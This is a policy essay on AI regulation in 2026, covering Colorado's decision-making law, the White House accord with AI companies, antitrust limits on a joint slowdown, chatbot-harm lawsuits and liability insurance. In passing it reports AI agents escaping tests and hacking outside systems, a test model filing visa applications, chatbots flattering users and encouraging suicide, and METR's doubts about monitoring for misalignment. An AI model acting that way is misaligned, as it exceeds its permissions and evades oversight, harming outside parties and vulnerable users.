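| Liability | Only the attorney general could enforce the Act | Same, but with rules for dividing fault in existing kinds of discrimination suit |
| Penalties | Up to $20,000 per violation | Enforcement under the same consumer protection law, after 60 days' notice to fix the problem until 2030 |

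The law covers much the same areas as before: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. Morrison Foerster (2026) therefore stresses that the law still applies broadly, though its duties are lighter. The law also makes allowances for insurers, lenders and health-care organisations that already follow comparable rules.

The biggest change is that companies no longer have to check beforehand whether their software makes mistakes more often for some groups than others. Suppose a landlord's screening software wrongly lists an eviction against a prospective tenant. The landlord has to tell her that they use the software and, if they reject her, explain its role within 30 days. She can then have the record corrected and ask a person to reconsider, but someone else may be living in the flat by the time she wins.

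The liability rules are stricter in one respect. The new law cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). A developer therefore can't use its standard contract to make a small customer pay for the developer's own discrimination. But the law does not let people sue over a missing notice, and anyone who sues for discrimination must still prove it under existing law.

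The penalties may be lower in practice than the law allows. If the landlord's company failed to send explanations to 500 rejected tenants, and each failure counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. Until 2030, however, Weiser or his successor must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem if it can be corrected, so the company could send the 500 letters late and pay nothing.

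### A reviewer who agrees with the machine

Colorado's new law could have the same weakness as New York's, because a company might claim that its software does not "materially influence" a decision. Weiser's draft rules of October 2026 are meant to prevent this by presuming that software influenced a decision if it produced output about the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome matched it. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

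In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful loan officer who reaches the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption. If the software and the officer are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no decisions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if the officer ignores the software.

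So agreement is weak evidence of influence. But only the company knows how its officer decided, and in New York the opposite presumption has left the public unable to tell who is breaking the law. Requiring companies to record how they reached a decision would avoid that, and seems a modest burden as long as the rules accept a short record.

### What business and consumer groups think

Business groups had criticised the 2024 Act's risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. For them, the repeal removed a costly process, but they now worry that the attorney general's rules will bring back some of the cost. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and complains that the attorney general's office has not published an estimate of the rules' cost. The request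 for more time is fair, because the rules may not be final until shortly before 1 January, but the pause in the xAI case makes it less urgent.

Crenshaw also opposes a rule that would let people see the scores that software gives them. Businesses fear that fraudsters or competitors could use the scores to work out how a model operates. But a rejected borrower may find it hard to challenge a decision without knowing the score behind it.

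Consumer groups have the opposite concern. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward, but EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. This concern matters more after the repeal because, without a general duty to prevent discrimination, consumers depend more on notices, explanations and reviews. If companies can avoid those too, consumers will have little protection beyond the discrimination law Colorado had before 2024.

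Both sides commented more on the new rules than on the repeal. The lopsided votes suggest that few legislators wanted to defend the 2024 Act by then, but they do not show that its duties were unworkable, since no company ever had to carry them out.

### The burden on deployers

New York's law puts all its duties on employers. Most of them rent their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues explain that the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. These employers therefore have to arrange audits of software they did not build, and usually neither they nor the auditors have access to the training data.

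Colorado can also regulate developers, and its draft rules would extend some duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain, according to Byte Back (2026). But deployers have most of the continuing work. A developer can write one set of documents for all its customers, while each customer has to send notices, answer requests and train somebody to review decisions. If the documents cost a developer $200,000 and each of 1,000 small landlords spent $2,000 a year, the landlords together would spend $2 million a year, ten times what the developer spent.

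This arrangement makes some sense because the landlord decides whom to reject and can correct individual mistakes that the developer may never hear about. But a landlord with a few dozen flats cannot tell whether the software is biased and has little power to make the developer fix it.

### Unfair decisions and dangerous abilities

Rules like these are well suited to addressing unfair decisions about individuals. When someone applies for a job or a loan, there is a specific decision to explain, and the applicant can contest it. With enough applicants, an auditor can also compare outcomes across groups. New York's failures came mostly from loose definitions and weak enforcement, which the city could improve without finding a new way to measure bias.

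Neither law covers what a model can do outside the listed uses. If an employer ranks applicants with a frontier model, the New York auditor compares selection rates but does not test whether the same model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or design a pathogen. A developer that never sells its model for a listed use has no duties under either law, however dangerous the model is.

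A legislature can add uses to the list. Colorado did so in 2026 with a separate law on chatbots, which the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes. From January 2027, chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, tell people they are talking to a machine, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Adding uses works when the harm comes from a product that somebody chose to offer, but not when agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did.

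## US federal policy of leaving AI to the companies

Under President Trump, US federal policy has moved close to the no-regulation option. Trump dropped the main duty that President Biden had placed on frontier developers, then tried to stop the states from imposing their own. Instead of setting rules, he signed a short accord with the heads of six AI companies in September 2026.

### Clearing away the rules

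Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Developers did not need permission to train or release models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued a second order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that told officials to review every policy and regulation agencies had based on Biden's order.

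That left regulation to the states, where legislators were introducing hundreds of AI bills. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected. Senate rules require every part of such a bill to concern money, so the Senate's version would have denied states grants from a new $500 million fund unless they suspended their AI laws.

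Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, then decided it would still endanger state laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, also voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. Still, its supporters could not find a majority even in a Republican Senate.

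Trump then acted on his own, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges agreeing with the Justice Department. The department joined xAI's case against Colorado four months after the order. Only Congress could override the states directly, and several bills in Congress would do so.

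Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) gave the government a larger role in vetting new models, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing.

### The accord of 29 September

By September 2026, AI companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers, and some AI executives were calling for a slower pace. Trump invited them to lunch at the White House. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

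The signed text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
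2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Trump signed alongside Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but did not agree to slow down. They accepted that it might in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

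The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and gave reporters a commercial reason for companies to comply: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Consumer protection law might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has long treated a broken public promise as deception, for instance when a company ignores its own privacy policy. But the signatories promised "robust" controls, and the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not robust.

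Each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish any results. Employers covered by New York City's hiring law also choose their own auditors, but they must publish some results.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will only "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

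### The promised overseers

At the signing, Trump promised to name someone within days to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Trump has more or less kept the first promise. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary,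 Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether these six people, all from the government, are the promised committee.

The force has no budget or statutory powers, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It first told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this order to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other problems. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

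Ferguson is the member with real legal power, because the FTC can demand documents and sue. The commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests. It is also investigating METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and would be an obvious choice for an outside auditor.

Officials may be lenient with the signatories. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation does not prove how the force will behave, but a regulator with fixed duties and a budget from Congress would have less freedom to do favours.

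### The case for no new rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is among the best advocates of this policy. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. The case for applying this approach to frontier AI has four premises.

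1. The worst harms are speculative, and the ordinary ones are already illegal.
2. Officials know too little about AI to write good rules.
3. Early rules protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from small ones.
4. Rules slow American developers and so help China.

Thierer concludes that the government should rely on general law and give AI a "learning period" without new rules. He defended the moratorium on state laws before a House subcommittee in May 2025.

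Congress has created a learning period before, for commercial spaceflight. Since 2004 it has barred the aviation regulator from making most rules to protect passengers, so that the industry could gain experience first. But those passengers consent to the risk in writing, and the regulator still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. Hugging Face was in the same position as the people on the ground, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

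The premise that AI's harms are either speculative or already illegal was easier to defend before 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's language on hacking to four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and to similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. A pandemic started with a model's help is still hypothetical.

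Thierer could reply that hacking was a crime long before AI, and that the FTC needed no new law to investigate. This reply is good but limited. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, and nobody at the companies seems to have intended that in these cases. The victims could still sue for negligence, once they knew whom to sue. General law depends on somebody discovering what happened, and much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies.

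Officials know less about AI than developers do, which is a better argument against detailed technical standards than against reporting. Under Biden's order, the government mostly asked developers for information. Repealing it left the government with less of the information it needed to write sensible rules or to decide that none were needed. Thierer would prefer companies to share information voluntarily, and some have let government experts test their models. But the Super Intelligence Force is now building its own reporting system, which suggests that its leaders did not think they were hearing enough.

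The claim that regulation protects large companies has some support, since market concentration rose briefly after Europe's privacy law took effect. But a high compute threshold, like the one in Biden's order, would exempt small developers.

Large companies sometimes oppose rules. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Voluntary standards can also favour incumbents. Six large companies will now meet to decide what good safety practice is, and a bank that buys AI may come to expect the same audits from a start-up that had no say in those decisions.

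### The race with China

The remaining premise has had the most influence in Washington. Trump and his allies argue that the country with the best AI will gain economic and military advantages, that China is close behind, and that American developers must not be slowed down.

What a rule does to the American lead depends on which stage of the work it slows. Suppose the lead is six months, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate, and a law requires a month of testing before each release. Developers can work on the next model while the government tests the current one, so the public lead falls to five months and stays there. Now suppose a law slows the research itself by a share *s*. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, a lead of *L* months disappears after

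*L* ÷ *s* months.

If the US has a six-month lead and slows its research by 10 percent, China catches up after 60 months. If the US slows by 50 percent, China catches up after 12 months. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak argument against requiring companies to report accidents, which hardly slows research.

Supporters of the argument can answer that small duties add up, especially if fifty states each impose some. That is a reason to replace state rules with a single federal one, but most of the moratorium's supporters did not propose one.

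China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules show that a country can require approval before release and remain competitive. They don't prove that safety rules are harmless, because they are mainly about political content and officials can relax them for a favoured company.

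The administration has not always put the race with China first. On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Computing power is one of the main things Chinese developers lack, so selling it to them may well do more to narrow the US lead than a state's paperwork requirements would.

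### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord has a precedent. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of the models' parameters against theft. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. On protecting parameters, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

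A company with a low score may have broken its word, or it may protect its parameters well and keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, as with New York's missing audits.

Other promises were specific enough to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Several did, but xAI published only a draft, promised to finish it within three months and missed that deadline too. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

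A company may also write exceptions into its own promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since losing customers to a less careful company would not make anybody safer. But if every company reserved that right, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

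METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is the best preview of an outside audit. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

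Self-policing worked here in one respect, because Anthropic let a critic, METR, examine it and METR published an unflattering review. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything, and METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable. A company with more to hide could also choose a more lenient auditor.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei has urged the industry to "pace the frontier", or develop the most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A company that slows down alone loses business to the others. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it.

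The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies compete partly by releasing better products sooner, so an agreement to delay releases can harm customers just as an agreement to raise prices can. Good intentions are a weak defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was unsafe.

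The reason for this strictness is that companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety's sake could also agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case that year.

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

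The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, because under a 2007 Supreme Court decision it is not enough that competitors behaved alike. OpenAI and Anthropic released models soon after calling for a slower pace, which should help their lawyers argue that there was no agreement.

Even a weak case can worry a company, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If an agreement kept prices $2 a month higher for 20 million subscribers over a year, the subscribers would lose $480 million and the companies would owe them $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

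Trump's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust liability either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The accord looks fairly safe, since it concerns audits and leaves each company free to release what it likes. The regular meetings are riskier if the companies discuss release dates.

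Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Sam Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make it easier for companies to share test results or warn a rival about a dangerous flaw. It would not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, so it could not protect companies from lawsuits over a joint slowdown.

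The companies can lawfully slow down together by asking Congress to require it, because antitrust law allows competitors to lobby jointly for a law. Such a law would apply to every frontier developer, so the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

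## Lawsuits over chatbot harms

Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue under ordinary state law even where no AI statute exists. American families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, mostly over suicides and over delusions that a chatbot allegedly encouraged. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and more states followed in October, eight of them on the same day. Under the no-regulation option, suits like these would be one of the main restraints on developers.

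### What a claimant has to prove

Most of the suits combine several claims. The details vary by state, but the main elements are these.

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the harm |
| Product liability: design defect | The chatbot is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the harm |
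| Product liability: failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Consumer protection | The company did something unfair, or something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |

Suppose a chatbot gives a 15-year-old dangerous dieting advice and she ends up in hospital. To prove negligence, her parents have to show that a careful company would have tested for this or stopped it. On a design defect claim, they could win by showing that a safer design was feasible, such as one that ends these conversations, and it may not matter how careful the company was. A state suing for deception has an easier task, because it can point to a false promise that the chatbot was safe for teenagers and may not have to prove that the chatbot made the girl ill.

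### Garcia's case against Character.AI

Megan Garcia brought one of the first prominent cases in October 2024. She sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February. Garcia alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*, and that he was exchanging messages with the character moments before his death.

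The company asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In a 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed without deciding whether any of the allegations were true.

The company's main defence was that users have a constitutional free speech right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. xAI also relies on free speech in its challenge to Colorado's law.

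The company also argued that it provides a service and that product liability does not apply to ideas. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's ruling that the app is a product when a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of an age check, but not simply over what a character said.

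The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about a chatbot that flatters its users, since the flattery consists of words. His argument is weaker for age checks. Goldman thought the Constitution barred the government from requiring them online, but a month after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography websites.

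Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google helped to build the underlying model and supplied computing services that the app could not exist without. If so, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component. Goldman fears that developers could then be liable for any product that others build on their models, and would stop offering access. The order does not go quite that far, because Conway relied on allegations that Google was unusually closely involved. But an ordinary developer that sells access to its model also supplies a component, so product builders have some reason to worry.

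No jury ruled on these claims. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). They did not disclose the terms at the time. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement can compensate a family, but other companies still do not know how much care the law requires.

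### The private suits against OpenAI

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid all users from bypassing its safety features. It also said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

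The terms of use are a weak defence if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore them. The repeated messages help OpenAI more because they show that it had safeguards, but they also suggest that the software detected the danger many times and continued the conversation.

Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for instance when a hospital fails to protect a patient in its care. A family might have to persuade a jury that the death was foreseeable and that a safer chatbot would have prevented it, even though the person may have been ill or unhappy for other reasons.

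Users who suffered delusions but no physical injury may face another obstacle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a federal court in New York that dismissed claims about addiction to online gambling because the state's product liability law requires physical injury.

Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide, such as a false accusation that a user posts on a social network. A chatbot company would have to argue that its model only reproduces other people's words, which is difficult when the model generates a new answer for each user. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect AI-generated text.

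Free speech could be a better defence, because courts have rejected many suits that blamed films, songs or games for a death. But Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, points out that the constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A chatbot also differs from a film because it can respond to what one troubled person has just told it.

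The cases are moving slowly. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve of them for joint handling, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

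A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT played a part in the deaths of a man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to dismiss the suit or pause it while the state cases proceed. The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

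Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend sued, saying he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. Such an order requires a potential victim who fears a particular person, so it would not help against a danger nobody outside the company has noticed.

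### The states' suits against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges in a complaint of 1 June that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data without parental consent. The state is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The first four of its ten counts rest on Florida's consumer protection law, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

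In one count, Florida contrasts OpenAI's assurances about safety testing with its conduct, alleging that Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review. If that is true, the state may be able to prove deception without establishing what caused any particular death.

Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The state values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so that penalty would be about 0.02 percent of the company's value. A court could count violations differently, and Florida is also seeking damages.

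On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to imitate emotion and agree with users to keep them talking.

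The suits also cover the summer's rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. For these claims, the states rely partly on OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, so the facts are less disputed. It is less clear how the attack harmed a consumer in Iowa. A state can argue that OpenAI misled its customers about safety, but that is an indirect way to punish a company for losing control of its software.

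OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate that version. It also reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

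The states hope to repeat their success against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, but those protections did not apply to Meta's competitors. OpenAI is right that a lawsuit against one company does not bind its rivals, though it has an obvious interest in asking for rules that apply to everyone.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states are also asking courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A state judge would then have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which AI researchers have not settled.

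Texas has also sued OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026). The article relays newsletter writer Luiza Jarovsky's view that other states and countries could copy the case.

### Shavell's test

The economist Steven Shavell explained when to use lawsuits and when to use regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared them on four points:

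1. **Knowledge.** If the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, liability works better, because the company chooses its own precautions.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed the company's assets, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
3. **Escape from suit.** If victims may never sue, for instance because they cannot tell who harmed them, regulation works better.
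4. **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts have work to do only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator also has to supervise companies that cause no harm.

OpenAI knows far more than any official about how ChatGPT behaves with distressed users, and it can change the model's behaviour quickly. The company's advantage is smaller for catastrophes, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, because governments hold secret information about weapons and the people who want them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report also suggest that developers may not know how dangerous their own models are.

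OpenAI could pay damages for many individual deaths, though a start-up might not be able to. A catastrophe could bankrupt even the largest developer. Its valuation would not help victims much, because investors would probably sell their shares as soon as they learned what the company had done.

People harmed by a chatbot often have good evidence, since the conversations may still be on a phone or the company's servers. But someone whose judgement slowly gets worse may never connect this to a chatbot, and a small loss is not worth a lawsuit. After a pandemic, investigators might never find out whether an AI model had helped cause it, or which one. They might also trace the help to an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, with no company record of its use.

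For chatbot harms, liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because no regulator could check hundreds of millions of conversations a day. Lawsuits still require lawyers and expert witnesses, and each family has to prove its own case. For catastrophic risks, regulation looks cheaper than usual because there are so few frontier developers to supervise.

By this test, liability is better for much of the harm that chatbots do to individuals, with some regulation for harms that are hard to trace, while regulation is better for catastrophes. Shavell expected that the best policy would often use both, and his argument does not require a government to abolish lawsuits when it passes a safety law.

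### A $50 billion company and a $500 billion disaster

A company worth $50 billion whose model causes $500 billion of damage can lose at most $50 billion, however much a court awards. If the probability of such a disaster is *p*, the expected damage is *p* × $500 billion, but the company expects to pay at most *p* × $50 billion, a tenth as much.

Suppose the probability is 2 percent and a $1 billion precaution would reduce it to 1 percent. The precaution would cut the expected damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, so society would gain far more than it spends. But the company's own expected payment would fall only from $1 billion to $500 million, so its shareholders would be better off without the precaution.

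Larger awards would not change this, because the company is already losing everything. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its executives might still take the precaution because they care about other people or their reputations, but the threat of a lawsuit alone would not persuade them.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the company to buy insurance. If it had to carry $100 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, victims could collect up to $150 billion. A fair premium for the cover, before the insurer's costs and profit, would be $2 billion at a 2 percent risk and $1 billion at 1 percent. The precaution would then save the company $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in its own expected losses, so it would be worth buying.

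This works only if the insurer can tell that the precaution halves the risk. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and insurance may even make the company more careless because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. Insurers can inspect a company, insist on safety measures, charge less for lower risks, or refuse to insure it. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

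Trout sees more potential in insurance against catastrophes that hurt outsiders than in insurance against harm to customers, who can punish a developer for a bad product by leaving. Trout therefore argues against requiring insurance for every AI risk and prefers a narrow requirement, with a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned jointly by its policyholders. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer it owned alone.

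A single insurer would not have to underprice the risk to win customers. Developers that owned it together would also have a reason to watch one another, since one company's accident would cost them all money. But they might protect one another from embarrassing inspections, or use the insurer's standards to keep out new rivals.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research. The proposal would prevent most insurers from selling this cover, so it is not an obvious sales pitch. Its main weakness is that nobody has the data to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If an insurer cannot tell whether a developer's risk is 1 percent or 2 percent, it has no way to reward the developer for halving it.

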